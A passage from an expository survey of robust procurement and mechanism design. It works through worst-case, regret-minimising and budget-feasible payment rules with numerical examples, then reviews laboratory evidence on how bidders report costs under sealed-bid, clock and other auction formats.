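of the efficient surplus. That is 77% if σ is 0.1, 50% if σ is 0.5 and 39% if σ is 0.9. When σ is close to 0, the first few metres provide nearly all the value, so the buyer can pay very little and still get almost everything. As σ approaches 1, value becomes nearly proportional to quantity and the ratio falls towards 1/e, or about 37%.

Bergemann and colleagues prove that no other payment rule, however complicated, has a higher ratio. Suppose the share that the city pays falls as the quantity rises past some point. A firm that stops there earns less from the next kilometre than it would under a constant share at the same level, so it lays less cable and the city does worse. If the share only rises, it settles near one level for tiny quantities and near a higher one for huge quantities, and at most one of those levels can be the best share.

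The rule is also close to what a buyer with a prior would choose. If the city believed that every cost from 0 to 0.5 was equally likely, it would order the same quantities and pay the same half share, minus a fixed fee of 0.5 million. The fee takes away all the profit of a firm with a cost of 0.5 and keeps out a firm with a cost of 0.6, whereas under the plain half share every firm lays some cable.

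These results assume a constant cost per kilometre. Suppose instead that the first kilometre is free, because the firm can use an existing duct, and every further kilometre costs 0.5 million. Under a half share the firm stops after one kilometre, and the city keeps 1 million of an efficient surplus of 2.5 million, a ratio of only 40%. Bergemann and colleagues show that costs of this kind, free up to a point and constant afterwards, are the worst among all costs that rise at least in proportion to quantity. If the city allows for them, the best share for it to offer falls to about 41% of the value, which secures it about 41% of the efficient surplus. As σ approaches 1, the ratio now falls to zero instead of 1/e, because the buyer has to offer nearly the whole value to avoid losing suppliers that are barely worth hiring, and a supplier with free early units then keeps almost everything.

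### The worst case first, then a prior

Buyers often have a prior that they only partly trust, or that someone else in the organisation doesn't trust. In *Robust Procurement* (2026), Mishra, Patil and Pavan study a designer who has a prior but needs approval from an authority that cares only about the worst case. The designer shortlists the mechanisms with the highest worst-case payoff, then picks the one that does best on average under its own prior.

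Suppose the city's engineers are sure that the cost is between 0.1 and 0.5 and think every value in that range is equally likely. Since the cost might be 0.5, no rule can guarantee the city a net benefit of more than 2 million. The simplest way to guarantee that much is to offer 2 million for 4 kilometres, which every firm accepts. Many other rules guarantee it too, but they all order exactly 4 kilometres from the most expensive firm and leave it no profit. Orders can't rise with cost if firms are to report their costs honestly, so every firm lays at least 4 kilometres under these rules.

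Without the authority, the engineers would use the rule that David Baron and Roger Myerson derived in 1982 for regulating a monopolist. It sets the quantity at which the value of one more kilometre equals the firm's virtual cost, here 2*c* − 0.1. A firm with a cost of 0.5 would lay only 1.2 kilometres. The shortlist adds a floor to this rule, so every firm with a cost above 0.3 gets the same contract of 4 kilometres for 2 million. The table shows the city's surplus in millions of euros.

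| Rule | Cost is 0.1 | Cost is 0.3 | Cost is 0.5 | Cost is 0.6 | Average under the engineers' prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City sees the cost | 10.00 | 3.33 | 2.00 | 1.67 | 4.02 |
| Half the value | 5.00 | 1.67 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 2.01 |
| 2 million for 4 kilometres | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Baron–Myerson | 5.56 | 2.36 | 1.60 | 0 | 2.75 |
| Baron–Myerson with a floor | 5.20 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.61 |

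The floor lowers the city's average surplus by about 5% and raises its worst case from 1.60 to 2 million. Under Baron and Myerson's rule, the city orders little from high-cost firms to reduce the information rent it pays low-cost ones. If few firms turn out to have low costs, the city gives up cable and saves little rent in return.

The fixed half share does worse than Baron and Myerson's rule at every cost the engineers consider possible. It does better when the true cost falls outside their range, as in the column for a cost of 0.6. Bergemann and colleagues criticize worst-case payoff in general because the best rule depends on the highest cost the buyer allows for, and a cost slightly above that can leave the buyer with nothing.

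Mishra and colleagues also let the authority doubt the value of the purchase. Suppose the authority fears that the cable may be worth 30% less than the engineers think, and the city can't change its order after learning the true value. The floor drops to about 2 kilometres, but under the rule the city now pays a firm with a cost of 0.1 about 14.5 million for 100 kilometres that may be worth only 14 million. To get approval, the engineers have to order less from firms with middling costs, which reduces the low-cost firm's information rent and so the price of those 100 kilometres.

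If the firm sells to consumers, a regulator can set its price instead of its quantity and let the quantity adjust to demand. Mishra and colleagues find that the best worst-case payoff is the same either way. Under the regulator's prior, setting prices works better when demand is very uncertain, and setting quantities works better when the regulator wants high markups.

### Keeping regret small

In *Robust Monopoly Regulation*, Guo and Shmaya (2025) consider a less informed regulator, who knows the most that any consumer would pay but not the monopolist's costs or the demand for its product. They show that the regulator's regret is the surplus lost through producing the wrong quantity, plus 1 − α times the firm's profit, where α is the weight the regulator gives to profit relative to consumers' gains.

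A regulator that cares only about consumers (α = 0) should cap the price at half the highest possible value. Suppose every consumer values the product at 1. With a cap of *k* and no costs, the firm charges *k* and the regulator regrets the *k* that consumers paid. If the firm has a fixed cost of *k*, it can make no profit and may not produce, in which case consumers lose the 1 − *k* they could have gained. The two regrets are equal at *k* = 1/2, as they were for the single job.

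If α is higher, the cap rises to 1/(2 − α) of the highest value, and the regulator also subsidises low prices to encourage production. The formulas in an earlier version, Guo and Shmaya (2019), give a price cap of 2/3 when α = 1/2. If the firm charges less, the regulator tops up its revenue to 2/3 per unit, but pays at most 1/3 in total when there is one unit per consumer. This limit stops the firm from producing units that cost much more than they are worth. The largest regret is then 1/3, compared with 1/2 when only consumers count.

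Guo and Shmaya choose regret because the worst-case payoff can't rank policies here. Consumers may value the product at less than it costs to make, and then no policy gains anything. Regret counts only losses that a better-informed regulator could have avoided. Bergemann and colleagues object that a policy chosen to minimize regret is tuned to the largest gains the regulator allows for. Suppose the regulator believes consumers might pay up to 1, but in fact none would pay more than 0.4. A price cap of 0.5 then does nothing, and a monopolist without costs can take the whole surplus. The regulator's regret is 0.4, which is within the 0.5 it was prepared to accept.

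### A fixed price or the actual bill

So far the buyer has seen only what the supplier delivers, but in defence or construction it can often audit the supplier's spending too. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole modelled this case in 1986, with a supplier that privately knows its baseline cost and can reduce it through effort the buyer can't see. A buyer with a prior does best by offering a long menu of contracts that share cost overruns in different proportions.

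William Rogerson showed in 2003, as Bergemann and colleagues recount, that offering the supplier a choice between a fixed price and reimbursement of its actual cost can achieve three quarters of the full menu's gain. Suppose the baseline cost is equally likely to be anywhere between €10 million and €20 million, and the supplier's best effort would save €4 million at a burden to itself of €2 million. If the buyer offers a fixed price of €10 million, a supplier with a baseline of up to €12 million accepts and makes the effort, because its total cost, including the burden, falls to €10 million or less. The others choose reimbursement and make no effort. Compared with reimbursing everybody, the buyer saves €200,000 on average. The full menu would save about €267,000 if the burden of effort rises with the square of the saving.

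The three-quarters figure applies to evenly spread costs and effort of this kind. Leon Chu and David Sappington extended the analysis in 2007 to more distributions and a wider set of simple contracts, and found a guarantee of 2/e, or about 74%. Both figures measure a simple menu against the best menu for the same prior, so they aren't directly comparable with the city's 50%, which is measured against a fully informed buyer. Daniel Garrett gave a different justification for the two-option menu in 2014, showing that it is the best robust menu for a buyer who doesn't know how hard it is for the supplier to cut costs. The buyer no longer has to guess about the supplier's effort, but the fixed price in the example still depends on a prior over baseline costs.

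### Many suppliers and a hard budget

The buyer in Singer's problem has no prior either, but it has a hard budget and faces many suppliers, each selling one item of known value. The buyer places no value on unspent money. The benchmark is the most valuable set of items it could afford if it knew each supplier's cost and paid only that.

In the obvious extension of the second-price auction, the buyer hires the best affordable set of suppliers and pays each one its threshold, the highest cost it could have claimed and still won. These payments can far exceed the budget. Suppose the budget is 60, nine suppliers have costs close to zero, a tenth has a cost of 60, and all the items are equally valuable. The buyer hires the nine, and each has a threshold of almost 60, so the buyer owes them almost 540 in total.

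Singer's rule for equally valuable items avoids this by testing each cost against an equal share of the budget, much like the welfare mechanism of Eden and colleagues. Suppose the budget is 60 and six suppliers have costs of 5, 8, 10, 13, 14 and 20. The buyer:

1. puts the reports in order, from the lowest to the highest;
2. finds the largest number *k* for which the *k*-th report is at most the budget divided by *k*. The fourth report, 13, is below 60/4 = 15, but the fifth, 14, is above 60/5 = 12, so *k* is 4;
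3. hires the first four suppliers and pays each of them the smaller of 15 and the next report, which is 14.

The buyer pays 14 each for four items, spending 56. If it knew the suppliers' costs, it would get five. No winner can raise its own payment, because it would lose the job by reporting a cost above 14. If the buyer paid 15 each instead, the supplier with a cost of 14 could report 12.5, displace the supplier with a cost of 13, and make a profit of 1.

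The rule always hires at least half as many suppliers as a fully informed buyer could. Suppose such a buyer could afford ten. The fifth- through tenth-cheapest suppliers then fit into the budget together, and the fifth-cheapest costs no more than any of the other five, so it costs at most a sixth of the budget. The rule allows it to cost up to a fifth of the budget, so the rule hires at least five suppliers.

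No rule without lotteries can guarantee more than half of what a buyer that saw the costs could get. Suppose every supplier has a cost of 31 and the budget is 60. The buyer can hire only one supplier, say A, and must hire one to guarantee any positive share. If A's cost falls to 1, A must still win and receive at least 31, since it could have reported 31. That leaves at most 29, which isn't enough to hire anyone else, although a buyer that saw the costs could hire A and another supplier for 32.

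The problem is harder when items differ in value. *Optimal Budget-Feasible Mechanisms for Additive Valuations* (Gravin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) gives one rule that secures a third of the benchmark without lotteries and another that secures half with them. The buyer sets a minimum value per euro and raises it, dropping suppliers that can't meet it, until it could pay all the remaining suppliers except the most valuable one at that rate. If this top supplier is worth at least twice as much as the others combined, the buyer hires only the top supplier. If it is worth at most half as much, the buyer hires only the others. In between, the buyer makes the top supplier an offer first. If the top supplier accepts, the buyer divides the remaining money into offers to the others in proportion to their value. If it refuses, the buyer can afford to hire all the others. The version with lotteries draws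 the top supplier's offer at random.

The best possible ratio with lotteries is half. Without them, it is a third against a tougher benchmark, in which the informed buyer could also hire a fraction of a supplier. Against the ordinary benchmark, no rule without lotteries can guarantee more than about 41%, and Gravin and colleagues leave open what the best such rule achieves. If each extra item adds less value the more the buyer already has, the best known guarantee is about 26%, from a 2025 auction by Han and Lu described in *Compensation Design* (2026).

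For some purchases, no guarantee is possible. In Singer's example, a buyer wants a corkscrew and several bottles of wine, and the bottles are worthless without the corkscrew. The buyer has to get the corkscrew at any price it can afford, so to keep the corkscrew's seller honest about its cost, the buyer must pay that seller the whole budget, leaving nothing for the wine.

### How plausible the worst cases are

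Anari, Goel and Nikzad (2014), in *Mechanism Design for Crowdsourcing*, point out that the proofs limiting these rules for budget-constrained buyers rely on unusual examples with only three workers, whereas a firm hiring online for small tasks may have thousands. They study markets in which each supplier's cost is tiny compared with the budget and find a rule that guarantees 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, the most that any truthful rule can guarantee there. If all items have the same value and no cost exceeds a twentieth of the budget, the guarantee is still about 59%.

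The improvement comes from buying only part of what some suppliers offer. Suppose all items are equally valuable, the budget is 60, 60 suppliers have zero cost, and many more have costs just above 1. A buyer that pays everyone the same price can hire the zero-cost suppliers, but a price high enough to attract any others would attract more than it can afford. It gets 60 items, while a buyer that knew the costs could get almost 120. Under the rule from Anari and colleagues, the buyer takes the full amount from the cheapest suppliers and a smaller fraction from more expensive ones. If the items are indivisible, it uses lotteries.

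The objection has less force against the fixed-share rule. With a constant cost per kilometre, the city secures half whatever the cost is, so that result does not depend on an implausible worst case. The lower figure of 41% does come from an odd case, where cable is free up to a point and then its cost jumps. If the cost of each extra kilometre instead rises steadily from zero, the city secures 58% under the same rule.

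A committee may also have a reason to minimise its largest regret even if no member expects the worst. Guo and Shmaya cite Leonard Savage's argument for doing so in a group whose members want the same thing but disagree about probabilities. Under this rule, no member has to accept a policy that looks like a serious mistake given their own beliefs.

A buyer can also put less weight on the worst case without ignoring it. Mishra and colleagues consider an authority that approves any rule whose guarantee is at least a chosen fraction of the best possible guarantee. In the fibre example, requiring the full 2 million cuts the city's average surplus from 2.75 to 2.61 million. Requiring only 1.8 million lowers the floor from 4 kilometres to about 1.9 and leaves the average at 2.74 million. The city can therefore raise its worst case from 1.6 to 1.8 million and lose only about 0.01 million on average,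 but raising it to 2 million loses about another 0.13 million.

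## How people bid under the two kinds of rule

Both guarantees depend on the prediction that suppliers will report their costs honestly when doing so earns them the most. Economists test such predictions by assigning laboratory subjects a private value or cost, paying them their profits in cash and comparing each bid with the most profitable one. Most of the experiments below are selling auctions, in which each bidder knows only their own value for the prize.

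### Sealed bids and clocks

Choosing when to drop out of an ascending clock auction is the same problem as choosing a bid in a sealed second-price auction, so bidding truthfully is a dominant strategy in both. *Information Impact and Allocation Rules in Auctions with Affiliated Private Values* (Kagel, Harstad and Levin, 1987) compared the two formats. Clock prices matched the predicted level after a short learning period, but sealed-bid prices stayed above it.

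Kagel and Levin (1993), in *Independent Private Value Auctions*, drew values between $0 and $28.30. With five bidders in a sealed second-price auction, only 27% of bids were within five cents of the bidder's value, and 67% were higher. Bids exceeded values by about $1 on average, whatever the value. Bidders had little chance to learn not to overbid, because overbidding usually costs nothing. Winners lost money a quarter of the time, so a given bidder lost money in only about 5% of auctions.

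Shengwu Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, attributes the gap between the formats to the reasoning they require. A strategy is obviously dominant if, compared with any alternative, its worst possible outcome from the point where the two first differ is at least as good as the alternative's best. For example, a supplier with a cost of 0.7 may face a clock auction in which the price falls. At a price of 0.9, leaving earns nothing, and staying until 0.7 earns nothing at worst, so the supplier can stay without thinking about its rivals.

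In a sealed second-price tender, a supplier with a cost of 0.7 earns nothing at worst by reporting 0.7, but could earn 0.3 by reporting 0.6 if the rival reports 1. To see that 0.6 is the worse report, the supplier has to notice that 0.7 would have won at the same price. The two reports lead to different results only when the rival's report lies between them, and in that case reporting 0.6 wins the job at a loss. Li proves that, for a single job, every mechanism with obviously dominant strategies is essentially a clock auction, possibly with a different clock for each supplier.

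Li tested this with 144 subjects in groups of four, with 18 groups per auction format, whereas the 1987 comparison had only two. The table shows how far the price was on average from the price honest bidding would have produced. In the second pair of auctions, the winner also had to beat a random mark-up, which made the format unfamiliar to everybody.

| Auction | Sealed, rounds 1–5 | Clock, rounds 1–5 | Sealed, rounds 6–10 | Clock, rounds 6–10 |
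|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $8.04 | $3.19 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| With random mark-up | $3.99 | $1.83 | $3.69 | $1.29 |

These errors are large, since an honest winner in the standard auction would expect a profit of about $4. Li found a similar gap when subjects shared out four cash prizes. When they submitted rankings in advance, 36% of games ended differently than they would have with honest rankings, compared with 7% when they took turns picking a prize. The problem persisted in a single round with stakes twelve times as high, where the figures were 40% and 8%.

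Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2021), in *Obviousness around the clock*, replicated Li's two standard auctions with 66 to 72 participants per format, and added formats in between to see which feature of the clock helps. After the first three rounds, the reduction in errors divided up as follows:

| Step from the sealed auction to the clock | Share of the improvement |
|---|---|
| Bidders submit sealed bids, then watch a clock replay them | About 50% |
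| Bidders drop out live on the clock | 12%, not statistically significant |
| Bidders also see when rivals drop out | Almost 40% |

Only the second step makes honesty obviously dominant, and it contributed the least. Li's theory fit behavior better in the first rounds of the standard auctions, when subjects bid far too little in every format but live clocks reduced the error.

In *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement*, Zhang (2026) offers another explanation, that a clock leads people to compare neighbouring bids. If a supplier with a cost of 0.7 compares reports of 0.60 and 0.61, the choice matters only when a rival's bid falls between them, and then 0.60 wins at a loss. Each such comparison moves the supplier towards 0.7. Zhang points out that a Sudoku puzzle has an obviously dominant strategy under Li's definition, because no other player is involved, yet people still find it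 hard. Watching a replay may also teach subjects from experience, and Zhang concedes that the replay experiment can't separate the two explanations.

Telling bidders more about the rule may not lead more of them to bid honestly. Zhang reports a 2023 experiment by Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas, who told some bidders that their rivals' bids set a price and that their own bid only determined whether they bought at that price. With five bidders, this explanation did not change how many bid honestly. A buyer could instead collect sealed bids and replay them on a clock, but a firm that tenders only once would see the replay too late for it to help. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch suggest practice rounds against robots.

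### The wish to win, risk aversion and losses

People also misreport when there are no rivals. Zhang cites a 2014 experiment in which Cason and Plott gave subjects a card worth two dollars and had them name a selling price. A price was then drawn at random, and subjects sold at that price only if it was at least as high as the one they had named, so naming two dollars was a dominant strategy. Five in six subjects named a different price the first time. Beliefs about competitors or ill will towards them can't explain these misreports.

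Enjoyment of winning is also a poor explanation. It would make buyers bid above their value and suppliers bid below their cost, but in sealed second-price tenders suppliers have tended to bid above their cost, as Bernard found in 2006. These suppliers lose jobs they would have wanted, and the buyer pays more.

Risk aversion can't explain errors in second-price auctions, where bidding one's true value is best however much a bidder dislikes risk. It could explain high bids in first-price auctions, the selling version of pay-as-bid procurement. In Kagel and Levin's first-price auctions with five bidders, 78% of bids were above the risk-neutral equilibrium.

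Kagel and Levin tested the risk-aversion explanation with a third-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the third-highest bid. A risk-neutral bidder should bid above its value, by a third with five bidders and by an eighth with ten. A risk-averse bidder should bid less than that, because the winner loses money if the third-highest bid is above the winner's value. With five bidders, 61% of bids were below the risk-neutral level, which fits risk aversion, but with ten, 60% were above it, which does not.

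In the third-price auction, as with the flat fee, even a bidder who plays the equilibrium can lose money. Kagel and Levin gave each subject $10 to cover losses and removed anyone who ran out. Three subjects went bankrupt in the third-price auctions and one in the second-price auctions. Ex post IR did not prevent the second-price bankruptcy because it rules out losses only for bidders who bid truthfully.

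These experiments can't show how a firm would respond to a large loss, because the subjects couldn't make one. Li's subjects kept their $20 participation payment even if their bids lost money overall. Subjects whose losses are limited have some of the same reasons to gamble as the poorly capitalised firms in the model of Burguet and colleagues.

### Reports that change a rival's profit

A supplier may also care what its rival earns. It might resent the rival, or want it to have less money when they next compete. Suppose A has a cost of 0.7 and lies by 0.1 in whichever direction hurts B. If B is honest and its cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average effects in the running example are:

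| Rule | A's report | A's own loss | B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay-as-bid | 0.6 | €5,000 | €17,500 |
| Second-price | 0.6 | €5,000 | €65,000 |
| Flat fee | 0.8 | €5,000 | €75,000 |

The second-price rule is much more exposed to spite than pay-as-bid, because A's report sets B's price whenever B wins. Under the flat fee, A's report determines how often B has to do the work. *An Externality-Robust Auction* makes the same point about selling auctions, where a spiteful bidder overbids to raise the price that a winning opponent pays. But spite doesn't seem to be the main cause of overbidding in selling auctions. It should affect low-value bidders most, since they expect to lose, whereas Kagel and Levin found that bidders overbid by about the same amount at every value.

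In *Robust Mechanism Design and Social Preferences*, Bierbrauer, Ockenfels and colleagues (2016) tested directly whether people lie to hurt someone else. They recruited 632 subjects for five treatments. In three of these, a buyer and a seller traded through mechanisms that were ex post incentive compatible and ex post individually rational. Each side had one of two possible types and knew the other's type, and subjects chose their reports from tables of payoffs.

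The first mechanism was the best for the seller if everybody was selfish. When the buyer had a high value and the seller a low cost, an honest buyer earned €3.99 and the seller €6.65. A buyer who claimed a low value earned €3.97 and cut the seller's earnings to €5.52. Eight of 63 buyers did this.

The second mechanism was externality-free, meaning that an honest player's payoff doesn't depend on the other player's report. In the same situation, the seller earned €5.33 whether or not the buyer lied, and only 1 of 64 buyers did. Lying cost the buyer two cents in both treatments, so carelessness about two cents can't explain the difference.

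The second mechanism still earned the seller slightly less, €4.77 on average against €4.82, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Making payoffs independent of the other side's report required less trade in some cases. The first mechanism would have earned the seller less than the second only if more than 38% of high-value buyers had lied. A third mechanism kept the original quantities and the buyer's payments but changed what the seller received, so that the buyer's report no longer affected the seller's profit. It earned the seller €4.90, significantly more than either of the others. It works only if the buyer's payment can differ from what the seller receives in individual deals. In one case, the buyer pays €7.40 and the seller receives €6.99.

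Each side knew the other's type, so the experiment isolates social preferences from risk and mistaken beliefs, but it can't show how risk or mistaken beliefs would affect reporting. It also doesn't compare BIC with DSIC, since honesty was a dominant strategy for selfish players in every treatment.

### Checking one report against another

Full surplus extraction relies on using one supplier's report to set another's payment. Bierbrauer and colleagues tested a similar idea in their other two treatments, with a tax scheme that Thomas Piketty proposed in 1993. One of two people is more productive than the other, and both know which, but the tax authority doesn't. The scheme compares their reports and makes honesty a dominant strategy. If both are honest, their combined welfare is 7.06 units, compared with 6.98 under the best schedule that taxes each person only on their own income.

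Under Piketty's scheme, the more productive person loses 0.02 by claiming to be less productive and reduces the other person's payoff by 1.66. Subjects told this lie in 21 of 126 cases. Under the ordinary schedule, where the liar also loses 0.02 but hurts nobody else, they told it in 4 of 126. Piketty's scheme was predicted to produce higher welfare, but this modest amount of lying reversed the ranking, with average welfare of 6.78 under Piketty's scheme and 6.93 under the ordinary schedule.

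The entry charges for correlated costs have the same weakness. In the example with costs of 0.5 and 1, a firm that reports 0.5 instead of 1 makes its rival pay 1/3 instead of receiving 1/6. The rival loses 0.5, which is what the whole job costs a low-cost firm.

Expected-externality payments do better on this point. In the software example, suppose the hospital raises its reported value from 0.6 to 0.7. The firm then does the work more often, which raises its average cost by 0.065, and its payment rises by the same amount. The hospital's report therefore has no effect on the firm's average profit, so a spiteful hospital that doesn't know the firm's cost gains nothing by lying. Bierbrauer and colleagues report that Felix Bierbrauer and Nick Netzer found conditions under which a Bayesian designer can have this property at no cost. Under the ex post conditions, requiring this property can reduce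 profit, as it did in the second trading mechanism.

The protection disappears if the hospital learns the firm's cost. If that cost is 0.5, the firm does the work whether the hospital reports 0.6 or 0.7, so reporting 0.6 only moves 0.065 from the firm to the hospital.

### Which guarantee the failures count against

Overbidding in the sealed second-price auction weakens the case for both guarantees, because the rule is both BIC and DSIC. A bid above value is a mistake whatever the bidder believes about its rivals. A bidder who misses a bid that is best in every case seems unlikely to find one that is best only on average. Under the flat fee, for example, a supplier would have to work out how often it expects to win at each report, or trust the buyer's calculation.

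Risk aversion undermines only BIC, and bidders' beliefs about their rivals also matter more when honesty is best only on average. Kagel, Harstad and Levin found that telling first-price bidders about their rivals' values raised average revenue, though less, and less reliably, than risk-neutral theory predicts. In Kagel and Levin's experiments, all ten first-price bidders bid more on average against nine rivals than against four. In a comparable second-price series, bidders bid too much, but most changed their bids by five cents or less when the number of rivals changed.

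Zhang reports that Georganas, Levin and McGee changed the size of the losses from overbidding in sealed second-price auctions and found that bids changed sharply, whereas McGee and Levin found little response to similar changes in clock auctions. The laboratory evidence therefore favours a clock over a sealed DSIC tender, at least for a single job. Clocks don't always help with more complicated decisions. Zhang describes a 2026 experiment by Brown, Stephenson and Velez on dividing a fixed quantity among several people, in which a step-by-step procedure with obviously dominant strategies produced the intended division no more often than direct reports did, because small mistakes added up over the steps.

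Social preferences weaken both guarantees wherever one bidder's report affects another's profit. The designer can more often remove this effect without giving anything up under the Bayesian guarantee than under the ex post one.

None of these experiments compares a rule like the flat fee with a second-price tender that picks the same winner and makes the same average payments. Such a test would need subjects who can lose real money and some rounds in which a rival's report leaks.
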